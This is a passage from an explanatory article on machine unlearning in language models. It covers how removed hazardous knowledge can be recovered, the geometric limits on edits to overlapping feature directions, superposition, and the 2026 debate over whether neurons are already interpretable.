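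Some of this incoherence existed before the recovery. On questions that the RMU version had already answered correctly, only 63% of the written answers gave sound support. Much of the apparent failure to recover knowledge may therefore be collateral damage to the model's ability to explain itself. Multiple-choice scores would also miss this damage. Further training on material unrelated to biology raised the RMU version's accuracy to nearly 70%. That training cannot have taught the missing facts, so re-teaching does not explain every recovery.

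### Whether connected facts leak more

The more connections a fact has to other knowledge, the more ways a model has to recover it. In experiments reported in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), related knowledge helped models infer facts that seemed to have been removed, even when the models had little confidence in that knowledge. Shah, Hu and Le (2026) found in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* that whether the most entangled facts survive unlearning best depends on the algorithm.

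They drew up a network of names for each of two subjects, the Harry Potter books and US senators of 2000 to 2010. Two names are linked if the source texts mention them together. A question's entanglement score adds up the names in it, counting each as

0.85^h,

where h is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure. A question that names one central figure and someone two links away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. The score describes connections in the texts and the question, so it is only an indirect measure of what the model stores together.

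The researchers applied two algorithms, WHP and GA+KL, to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, retrains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. GA+KL runs gradient ascent on the facts and penalises changes to other answers.

Before unlearning, the models recalled facts more often when the question had a higher entanglement score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After GA+KL they were negative for every model on both subjects, at −0.14 to −0.25.

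Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP mostly overrides the model's answers, so whatever made a fact easy to recall still makes it easy to recall. They suggest that gradient ascent repeatedly disturbs the weights that many of the unwanted facts share, which damages the best-connected facts most. If so, gradient ascent, the more thorough algorithm, should also do more damage to retained facts that use those weights. The researchers confirmed that the models kept their general ability, but that is a weak test of damage to those retained facts.

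To test for a causal effect, they rewrote questions to mention more or fewer names while asking the same thing. Adding names to low-scoring questions raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. Removing names from high-scoring questions lowered recall from 74% to 12% after WHP, but raised it from 37% to 62% after GA+KL. If the extra names had worked only as hints, they should have helped both sets of models.

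Some of the figures do not fit this account. Before the rewriting, models treated with GA+KL recalled 37% of the high-scoring questions and 13% of the low-scoring ones. A negative correlation would imply the opposite. Appeals to authority, the style with the highest average entanglement score, also raised recall after GA+KL by 5 to 17 points in all eight combinations of model and subject. The reversal may well be real, but wording evidently affects recall in ways the score does not capture.

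After GA+KL, the models were also more likely to fabricate answers when a question was highly entangled. A test that checks only whether the right answer is gone would count those fabrications as successful forgetting.

### Reading a claim of low damage

The ordinary test can sometimes show that comparing two methods' side effects is unfair. On the senators, WHP lowered the largest model's recall only from 55.5% to 50.6%, while GA+KL lowered it to 29.4%, so milder side effects from WHP would be weak evidence that it is more precise.

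But two methods can also bring the ordinary test score down equally and still differ in how much they removed, as in this invented example:

| | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous accuracy before unlearning | 65% | 65% |
| Hazardous accuracy after unlearning | 30% | 30% |
| The same after retraining on independent facts | 60% | 40% |
| Loss on neighbouring subjects | 2 points | 8 points |

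On the ordinary test, C seems to achieve the same removal as D with a quarter of the damage. After retraining, only 5 points of C's removal are left, compared with 25 of D's. D's greater damage might be necessary for deeper removal, or some of it might be avoidable. To find out which, a developer would have to strengthen C until accuracy after retraining also stayed at 40%, and then measure the neighbours again. C might never reach that level, as none of the methods in Deeb and Roger's experiments came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts.

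Sondej and Yang came closer to this kind of comparison. They measured how much forgetting survived retraining under a limit on damage, but the limit covered only general text, not neighbouring subjects.

In early results, CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only 1.5 points. The evidence that it had removed the knowledge was a low score on multiple-choice questions, but the audit recovered many of the suppressed cybersecurity answers by cancelling a single direction. The 1.5-point drop therefore measures at most the damage done by hiding the knowledge rather than removing it.

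Both measurements also have to come from the same version of the model. A developer who repairs neighbouring concepts after unlearning has to test the removal again, because the repair can restore the target concept. This happened when Ko and colleagues retrained a model on the harmless questions it had failed.

How strict the removal test should be depends on who has access to the model. If users can only send questions to a hosted model, hiding the knowledge may be enough, as long as it stays hidden when they reword their questions. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain them, so the damage figure means little unless tests show that the knowledge stays gone after retraining.

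## How much damage shared directions make unavoidable

Even if a developer knows exactly which direction represents virology in one layer of the biology tutor, deleting it can still damage immunology if immunology's direction overlaps with it. Geometry alone sets a minimum for some of this damage, which depends on the size of the overlaps and the kind of edit. The simplest kind is a linear edit, which multiplies every activation x by the same matrix P.

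### Deleting one of two overlapping directions

Let v be the direction for virology and u the direction for immunology, each with length 1. Their overlap is the cosine ρ = u·v, which is 0 when the directions are perpendicular, 1 when they are the same and −1 when they are opposite. The obvious edit is a perpendicular projection, which subtracts whatever part of an activation lies along v:

Px = x − (v·x)v.

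This sends v to zero and turns u into u − ρv, whose squared length is

1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ².

A slanted projection can spare immunology. It also subtracts a multiple of v, but it sets the amount using a direction w that is perpendicular to u:

Px = x − (w·x)v, where w = (v − ρu)/(1 − ρ²).

Here w·u = 0, so immunology does not change, and w·v = 1, so virology still goes to zero. But the edit must lengthen some other activations. Write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)s, where s is a unit vector perpendicular to v. A linear edit that deletes v and leaves u unchanged must turn √(1 − ρ²)s into u, so it stretches s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves that the edit's largest stretch cannot be smaller than this factor, and that a linear edit can reach this minimum.

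For example, let virology be (1, 0), immunology (0.6, 0.8) and botany (0, 1). The perpendicular projection shortens immunology to (0, 0.8). The slanted projection leaves immunology unchanged but damages botany instead, moving it to (0.75, 1). A passage about botany now extends 1.25 along immunology's direction, up from 0.8, so the model is more likely to confuse the two.

| Cosine ρ | Neighbour's squared length after perpendicular projection | Stretching needed to spare the neighbour | Least change to the neighbour if nothing may stretch |
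|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.005 times | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.15 times | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 times | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | Impossible | 1 |

The last column, which comes from a more general version of the bound, gives the smallest distance the neighbour's direction must move if the edit deletes the target completely and lengthens no activation. The sign of the cosine doesn't change these values.

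When the cosine between two concepts' directions is 0.1, removing one does negligible damage to the other. At 0.5, a slanted projection still does little damage. The damage is severe only for concepts whose directions are almost the same as the target's. At a cosine of 1, a linear edit that deletes one concept must also delete the other.

### Sparing every other feature at once

A real layer has many features to protect. The developer can protect several of them with one slanted projection by choosing a w perpendicular to their directions, but only if virology's direction is not a linear combination of those directions.

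Once the other features span the space, meaning that every possible activation is a combination of their directions, no linear edit can delete virology and leave all of them exactly intact. Call the other directions u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Virology's own direction must then be some combination of them:

v = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + …

If the edit leaves every u unchanged, it also leaves this sum unchanged, so Pv = v and the edit does not remove virology. Adding a constant to every activation does not help, because it would disturb the features the developer wants to keep.

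The three features drawn 120 degrees apart on a sheet of paper are a small example. The directions for immunology and botany add up to the exact opposite of the direction for virology, so an edit that preserves immunology and botany has to preserve virology too.

If a layer stores many more features than it has dimensions, removing one concept from it will probably damage others at least slightly. The damage may be too small to notice, depending on how much the features' directions overlap.

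### How much overlap the width of a layer forces

A layer with n = 4,096 dimensions cannot store N = 65,536 features in directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but the directions can be nearly perpendicular. The Welch bound, a 1974 result, gives the smallest average overlap any arrangement can have.

To derive it, put the cosine of every pair of features into a square table with N rows and N columns. Each feature has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to N. The eigenvalues of the table also add up to N, and at most n of them are above zero because the directions have only n dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when those n are equal, at N/n each, which gives N²/n. This sum equals the sum of all the squared cosines. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the N(N − 1) remaining entries gives

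average of ρ² ≥ (N − n)/(n(N − 1)).

For this layer, the minimum mean squared cosine is about 0.00023, so the root-mean-square cosine need only be about 0.015. A typical pair of features could be within one degree of perpendicular. Deleting one feature with a perpendicular projection would then remove about 0.02% of the other's squared length.

Adding more features hardly changes this. However many the layer stores, the forced root-mean-square cosine never exceeds 1/√n, which is 1/64 or about 0.016.

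An average could hide a few large overlaps. As *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out, the Welch bound does not identify which pairs overlap or how much harm a particular overlap does. But crowding alone is unlikely to produce overlaps as large as a cosine of 0.5 or 0.9. If a network placed all 65,536 directions at random, the largest cosine among the roughly two billion pairs would be about 0.1, and removing one direction in that pair would take away 1% of the other's squared length.

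Typical overlaps in real models seem to follow this geometry. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and measured the overlaps between the vectors that each model uses to score possible next tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/n as models got wider, as the forced minimum does.

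Those vectors represent tokens, so they are only indirect evidence about concepts such as virology. In the small artificial networks that Liu and colleagues trained, frequent features were also closer to perpendicular than rare ones. Hazardous knowledge is rare in ordinary text, so its overlaps could be larger than average.

### What sparsity adds

Small overlaps can add up when many features are present at once. Suppose 300 features are active at strength 1, each with a cosine of 0.015 or −0.015 to immunology. If the signs are random, the features' contributions to immunology's reading mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.26. If all 65,536 features were active, the error would be almost 4, well above the signal of 1 from immunology itself. A layer can therefore store this many features only because most of them are absent from any one input.

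The number of dimensions a layer needs also depends on the guarantee its designer wants. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a linear readout of k active features. If the readout only has to work with high probability for a given set of active features, the required number of dimensions grows in proportion to k times the logarithm of the total number of features. If it must be guaranteed to work for every possible set, the number grows with k². Doubling k would roughly double the first requirement and quadruple the second.

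Sparsity also lets a network tolerate very large overlaps between features that rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension. The network reads each feature by keeping values on that feature's side of zero and setting values on the other side to zero. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, this method recovers about 99% of the variation in each. A purely linear readout recovers only half, however rare the features are.

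### Limits that apply only to linear edits

If a network represents virology as positive values along one dimension and botany as negative values, a linear edit can only rescale the whole dimension, so it must remove both features or neither. A nonlinear edit can set the positive values to zero and leave the negative ones unchanged, which removes virology without affecting how the network represents botany.

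The same is true with many features. If the developer knew virology's strength f on a particular input, subtracting fv would remove its contribution exactly and leave every other feature unchanged, even where the directions overlap. This is consistent with the spanning argument, because finding f from the activation generally requires a nonlinear calculation.

Shi and colleagues review conditions under which an algorithm can recover all the feature strengths exactly by searching for the sparsest combination of features that explains an activation. The number of dimensions required is then roughly proportional to the number of active features. Sparse autoencoders are a practical but imperfect approximation to this search.

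The minimum stretching and the spanning argument therefore constrain only linear edits to one layer's activations, not nonlinear edits or unlearning that changes how several layers store and use a concept. The Welch bound holds for any edit because it concerns only how much the directions must overlap. Inferring damage from that overlap requires a further assumption about how the model reads its features.

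Every removal method fails when different inputs produce the same activation. Suppose virology and botany lie in opposite directions on the same axis. Virology at strength 0.3 combined with botany at 0.6 then produces the same activation as botany alone at 0.3, and no edit or later layer can distinguish the two inputs from that activation. The network lost this information before anyone tried to remove virology, so the loss is not collateral damage from the removal.

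### Learned similarity or lack of room

If limited room forces only tiny overlaps, heavy damage to neighbouring concepts probably comes from larger overlaps that the model learned. Several findings support this. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examined 95,206 pairs of sparse-autoencoder features and found that the more two features' directions overlapped, the more similar a language model's descriptions of them tended to be.

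Training can create these overlaps because they are useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text. The networks had to compress each list into a few hundred numbers and then rebuild it. Words that often occurred together received overlapping directions, so one helped the network recover the other. For example, when "December" and "Christmas" both appeared, the signal for "December" strengthened the network's output for "Christmas".

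The network depended almost entirely on related words to rebuild some words. It could hardly rebuild "Beatles" from a list that contained no other word, but it did much better when related words were present. In 81% of the test passages that mentioned the Beatles, it reconstructed the word better than it did from the word alone. Deleting the related words' directions would presumably damage the network's reading of "Beatles". That damage would involve both entanglement in the network and statistical dependence in the text.

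However, the number of dimensions affects how similar the network makes its directions. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, Prieto and colleagues saw distinct clusters of related words. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions. They returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, because overlapping directions let the network perform the same task with smaller weights. In a separate experiment with 12 artificial features, the overlaps disappeared as the number of dimensions approached 12.

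A network with too few dimensions therefore tends to overlap related concepts much more than geometry requires. The similarities it learns between concepts explain which ones overlap and why some overlaps are so large, but a wider model might learn smaller overlaps.

Features can also overlap heavily without having similar meanings. In 1,200 training runs on artificial data, Samanta and colleagues checked how often two chosen features ended up in nearly opposite directions. This happened in 13 of 240 runs when the features occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Those layers had at most 16 dimensions, and such an arrangement is less necessary in a wide layer.

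The pattern of damage after unlearning also fits learned similarity. Su and colleagues found that damage fell with distance from the forget set. If evenly spread crowding were the main cause, unrelated subjects would be damaged about as much as neighbouring ones. *GONE* (2026) grouped retained facts by how similar their representations were to those of the forgotten facts. After unlearning, the average probability of a correct answer was 10 percentage points lower in the most similar quarter than in the least similar one. The bound that Wang and colleagues propose for image generators also starts from overlap measured in a trained model. That overlap can be far larger than the model's width requires.

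These comparisons cannot establish the cause on their own. Facts with similar representations usually concern similar subjects, so statistical dependence or an imprecise algorithm could produce the same pattern. A stronger test would be to train models that differ only in width, remove the same concept equally well from each, and compare the damage to neighbouring facts. If learned similarity matters more than limited width, the wider models should still show most of the gap in damage between neighbouring facts and unrelated ones.

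### Tracing the damage in a small network

Samanta and colleagues also tested removal in a network small enough to trace each feature's contribution. An encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers, and a decoder rebuilds them. Each feature is independently present in 10% of inputs. The researchers gave the target feature and one neighbour exactly opposite directions (cosine −1), then compared several ways of removing the target from 30 such networks.

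In the table, detection is the AUROC for predicting from the network's output whether the target is present. Error is the average squared error in rebuilding the neighbour.

| Intervention | Detection of the target | Error in the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete the shared direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train the decoder to suppress the target | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

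Deleting the shared direction more than doubled the neighbour's error. An output that always marked the neighbour as absent would have an error of about 0.04, so the edit left nothing useful in the network's output for the neighbour. LEACE, which does not protect a neighbour on the same axis, did almost as much damage.

Suppressing the target in the decoder did not damage the neighbour. Each output in this network has its own weights, and the encoder stayed fixed, so changing the target's output could not affect any other. A language model's later layers use many of the same weights for different concepts, so the same approach may do damage there.

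The suppression also left the target partly recoverable. The decoder adds a constant, called a bias, to each output and then replaces negative numbers with zero. Training had kept the target's signal below zero, so it did not appear in the output. When the researchers restored only the target's old bias, detection rose from 0.504 to 0.820. In a larger set of 100 networks, the restored output identified 35.5% of the inputs that contained the target, with false alarms on about 1% of the others. This test requires a saved copy of the old bias, so an outsider might not be able to repeat it.

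Restoring the bias works less well when other parts of the network can change. With an additional trainable layer, restoring the bias raised detection only from 0.509 to 0.538, while detection before suppression was 0.787.

When the researchers also let training alter the encoder, the length of the target's vector fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the old bias no longer helped. The average error on the other 15 features also fell, from 0.0228 to 0.0152. Most of that improvement came from training the encoder, since networks that did so without suppressing the target reached 0.0165. Still, this method removed the target much more deeply than suppressing the output did, and it did no overall damage to the retained features.

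The four compressed numbers still held some information about the target. A linear classifier could hardly detect it, but a more flexible one reached an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931. The remaining signal was fragile, since adding a little noise to the numbers reduced its AUROC to chance.

Training the other outputs was enough to weaken the target. When the researchers started from networks with a suppressed target and trained only the 15 other outputs, the length of the target's vector shrank to 0.0025. When they repeated the training with the target absent from every input, the length stayed at 0.2000. In this data, the target's presence doesn't help predict the other features, so its contribution only interferes with them. Under simplifying assumptions, Samanta and colleagues prove that this interference adds an error proportional to the square of the contribution's size. Training reduces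 the error by shrinking the contribution.

That argument depends on the features being independent. When the target helps predict its neighbours, as "December" helps predict "Christmas", training on the neighbours may preserve part of the target. The same process could help explain why the removed knowledge returned when Ko and colleagues repaired a model's answers to neighbouring questions. The researchers who studied the small network do not claim that large language models behave like it, but their work does show that damage from a shared direction need not be permanent if training can change how the network stores its features.

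### Reducing the overlap in a language model

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested whether smaller overlaps make edits more selective. They begin with a bound on the side effects of changing one feature's strength by δ. Suppose K of the N features are active, at random and with independent strengths that average zero. The average squared difference between the intended output and the actual one is then at most

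½a²(N − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²).

Here μ is the average squared cosine between features, σ² is the variance of the active strengths, and a is the largest factor by which the output calculation can amplify a change in strengths. Halving μ halves the limit. The limit also grows with the number of active features and the size of the edit.

The formula sets an upper limit on the side effects, so they must be small when the overlaps are small. It does not prove that large overlaps must do harm, and in the researchers' numerical example the actual effects were well below the limit. The formula also assumes that the model reads the features linearly, so a nonlinear readout could suffer less damage.

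For the experiment, Miller and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions per layer. They took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which 20 could be active on each token, and proceeded in two steps:

1. They trained the autoencoder further on mathematics problems, with a penalty on overlaps between its directions.
2. They froze the directions, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of the model's 26 layers, and trained the rest of the model to work with it. All information passing that point had to go through the autoencoder.

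They repeated this at three penalty strengths and once without the penalty. Stronger penalties reduced the overlaps, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics did not change significantly. At least for this task, the model did not need all the overlap in the ordinary dictionary.

The researchers then found features for 12 male first names. While the model solved a problem about one of these names, they turned off that name's feature and turned on another's. They tested every combination of original and replacement name on 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 tests. The correct new name appeared in 62.2% of answers from the model without the penalty and 74.9% from the model with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly between the models.

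In one example, researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums. The model wrote about Aquaman but still correctly calculated that he would write 624 pages of letters in a year.

Swapping animals gave more direct evidence about damage to other abilities. Math accuracy was 72.5% with the strongest penalty and 62.8% without it, and the new animal appeared about equally often either way. On Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties again made name swaps more successful but did not improve math accuracy.

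Other measurements were mixed. On the name problems, the strongest penalty increased the share of the original wording that survived a swap from 76.3% to 77.3%. The two weaker penalties reduced it to 74.6% and 73.0%, so side effects did not fall steadily as the directions became closer to perpendicular.

The strongest penalty also left the model using about a third fewer features, so some of the benefit may come from storing fewer concepts. If the missing concepts were useful outside mathematics, losing them would be collateral damage. The researchers could have missed such a loss because they tested the models mainly on the kind of problem used in training.

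Changing a name is also an easier edit than removing virology from a biology tutor, because the answer to a sum does not depend on the name of the person counting.

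## How much real networks mix unrelated concepts

The toy networks in superposition research store unrelated features together to save room. In late 2026 researchers argued over how far trained models do the same, which affects how cleanly a developer can hope to remove a concept. If the biology tutor stores virology with botany merely because the two rarely occur together, removing virology may damage botany, but a model that happened to store them separately would avoid that damage. Virology may also share parts with immunology because both require knowledge of how viruses enter cells. Most well-trained models would probably have this second kind of overlap, because it is useful.

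Most of the argument concerns neurons in the MLP layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

### The original evidence

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Another well-known neuron in the early image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition may explain this mixing, since reusing a neuron for features that rarely occur together does little harm. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that had to represent 400 features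 with 30 neurons. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer language model for interpretability in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

Much of the field then turned from single neurons to sparse autoencoders. The older view still has support. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls polysemanticity in language models "widespread".

### The claim that networks are already clean

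Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the early evidence, some of which he had helped find. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

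He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, where he had once found almost no interpretable neurons, 99% to 100% became easy to interpret. He then varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. The smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars. Even the smaller networks did not combine unrelated things. Removing sports cars from a small network would therefore probably damage its recognition of lorries, but not of cats.

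For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

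Deleting a neuron also removes its weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Deleting it would presumably make the model slightly worse at writing about steam engines, even though the neuron has one clear main function. Cammarata thinks neurons acquire such secondary responses as they develop in training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call it polysemantic.

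### Testing the claim on one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports the measurements that accompany Cammarata's essay. The model studied was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

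They then traced which other parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped the neuron's activity into modes, each with its own function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which let a judging model distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

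These results support the claim that most neurons can be understood, but they are weaker evidence that neurons separate closely related concepts. A judge who knew only that a neuron responds to "biology" could probably tell virology passages from random text, so the 95% figure does not show that the description, or the neuron, distinguishes virology from immunology.

The 2.9% is also an average over all text. If the whole increase fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 2.9 times the model's average loss. Rare knowledge such as virology could therefore depend on the weak activations without changing the average much.

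Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but these are hard to count because concepts that look unrelated may be connected. They describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Colorado has tornadoes, and "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado".

Other researchers reacted sceptically to Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's, because a network could be easy to understand even if researchers have not yet worked out most of it.

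### What neurons add to the output

Earlier studies mostly classified neurons by the text that activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs, since it is active both on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the Bible. But it has the same effect in both cases, making the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper and John is the traditional author of the fourth Gospel.

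A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also found that many neurons usually had to change before the model got a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Changing a few neurons can hide a fact that many others still store, which may help explain why restoring a few dozen neurons brought back some suppressed answers in their audit of unlearned models.

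Switching off the "John" neuron to remove knowledge of hacking tools would make the model less likely to name the password cracker John the Ripper, but presumably also less likely to name John as the Gospel's author. Even though the neuron has one clear function, removing it would damage the model's output on an unrelated subject.

Arora and colleagues, whose comparison with sparse autoencoders also favours neurons, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the neurons that make "have" more likely than "has" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough. The preference for "have" survived almost intact when the researchers replaced each of the remaining neurons' activations with its average over a set of sentences, but almost disappeared when they replaced only the activations of those 200 or so.

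A circuit of this kind leaves out some of the neurons behind an answer, because the averages still carry whatever the sentences have in common, including the prediction that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore account for the choice between singular and plural, and other neurons account for the rest of the answer.

Arora and colleagues also asked a related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 23 of the 257 neurons their method picked out and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

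That neuron seems to control whether the model names a capital at all, so it does not contradict the finding that a fact usually depends on many neurons. It would still be a bad target for removal, because removing it to stop the model from saying "Austin" would probably also stop the model from naming most other state capitals.

### Connections that only do harm

In 2026, the strongest evidence for packing came from the connections between parts of a network. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson studied a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, small enough for them to measure individual connections (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but only 256 numbers in its residual stream.

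The model turns each token i into a vector eᵢ and scores each possible next token j with another vector uⱼ. The direct connection between them has the strength

wᵢⱼ = eᵢ · uⱼ.

The vectors that determine these roughly 16.8 million connections contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so the connections cannot all vary independently, and some take values that serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it has no effect on the model's predictions or makes them worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly had earlier studied the same phenomenon in an artificial network in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025).

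One such connection appeared while the model was completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the next token should be "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data, so the connection can only do harm. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so the example doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder or any other learned dictionary.

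Turner and colleagues then rewrote the whole model as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.33. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections improved the predictions on average and 12.7% had no effect. Most of the rest made the predictions slightly worse. The most influential connections were overwhelmingly useful, and in each family the strongest useful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

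Interference therefore occurs in this model, but training has kept its effects small. They may be even smaller in wide models, because the overlaps forced by limited room are about a quarter as large in a layer with 4,096 numbers as in a layer with 256. The experiment also covers only one layer and a short training run, and the loss was still falling when the run ended.

The arithmetic behind interference is a problem for unlearning in any case. If a developer changes one entry of the vector for "IN" to weaken one connection, its connections to nearly all 4,096 possible next tokens change. Changing many entries in a coordinated way can cancel most of these side effects, but not all, because the developer cannot control 4,096 connections independently with 256 entries.

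### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If she is right, both sets of results could be correct. The residual stream needs compression more because it must carry information between all the layers in relatively few numbers. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also notes that one method of breaking a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

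If Linsefors is right, where a developer intervenes could matter a great deal. Steering and concept erasure often act on the residual stream, where directions overlap. Editing neurons directly could target a concept more precisely. It might also avoid the reconstruction errors that PISCES introduces when it rewrites a neuron's vector with a sparse autoencoder. But each neuron still adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers could incorrectly process the result of even a well-chosen edit.

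### Larger models need more neurons at once

The 2.9% result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended it to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found how many neurons they had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which have no router, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

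| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts make it less likely that a person could read everything a large model does on one token. They don't show whether its neurons mix unrelated concepts, because a larger model with separate neurons for finer distinctions might use more of them at once even if each responded to only one concept. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

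The same post gives a more direct reason to doubt that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are unusually selective. They look that way when researchers measure them only on the tokens that the router sends to them. But in two such models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The source of the selectivity may not matter much for removing a concept, though. If an expert never receives tokens about botany, deleting one of its neurons cannot directly damage the model's output about botany, however the neuron would have responded to those tokens.

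### Why clean neurons don't make a fact removable

A fact usually joins several concepts. Even if some neurons represent only Texas and others represent only state capitals, neither group contains the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Deleting the Texas neurons would damage knowledge of Houston, and deleting the capital neurons would damage knowledge of Sacramento. To remove only the fact about Austin, a developer has to change what the model does when both groups are active. CIR attempts something similar by excluding from its updates the directions that many texts share.

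Many neurons contribute to each fact, so removing one fact can seriously damage closely related ones even if it hardly affects distant subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every fact depends on 30 neurons and the model gets it wrong once 20 of them are off. The developer switches off 20 of the neurons behind a virology fact. A botany fact that shares two of those 30 neurons loses at most 2, so the model still gets it right. An immunology fact that shares 25 loses between 15 and 20, depending on which neurons the developer chooses, and if it loses 20, the model gets it wrong too. A more precise choice can spare up to 5 of those neurons, but the other 15 losses are unavoidable because the virology fact has only 5 neurons that the immunology fact doesn't share.

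None of this requires a neuron to mix unrelated concepts. If Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure also held for a circuit of 200 neurons, about two of them would add something unrelated. Arbitrary mixing within neurons therefore seems unlikely to cause most of the damage to neighbouring concepts. Overlaps in the residual stream could still contribute.

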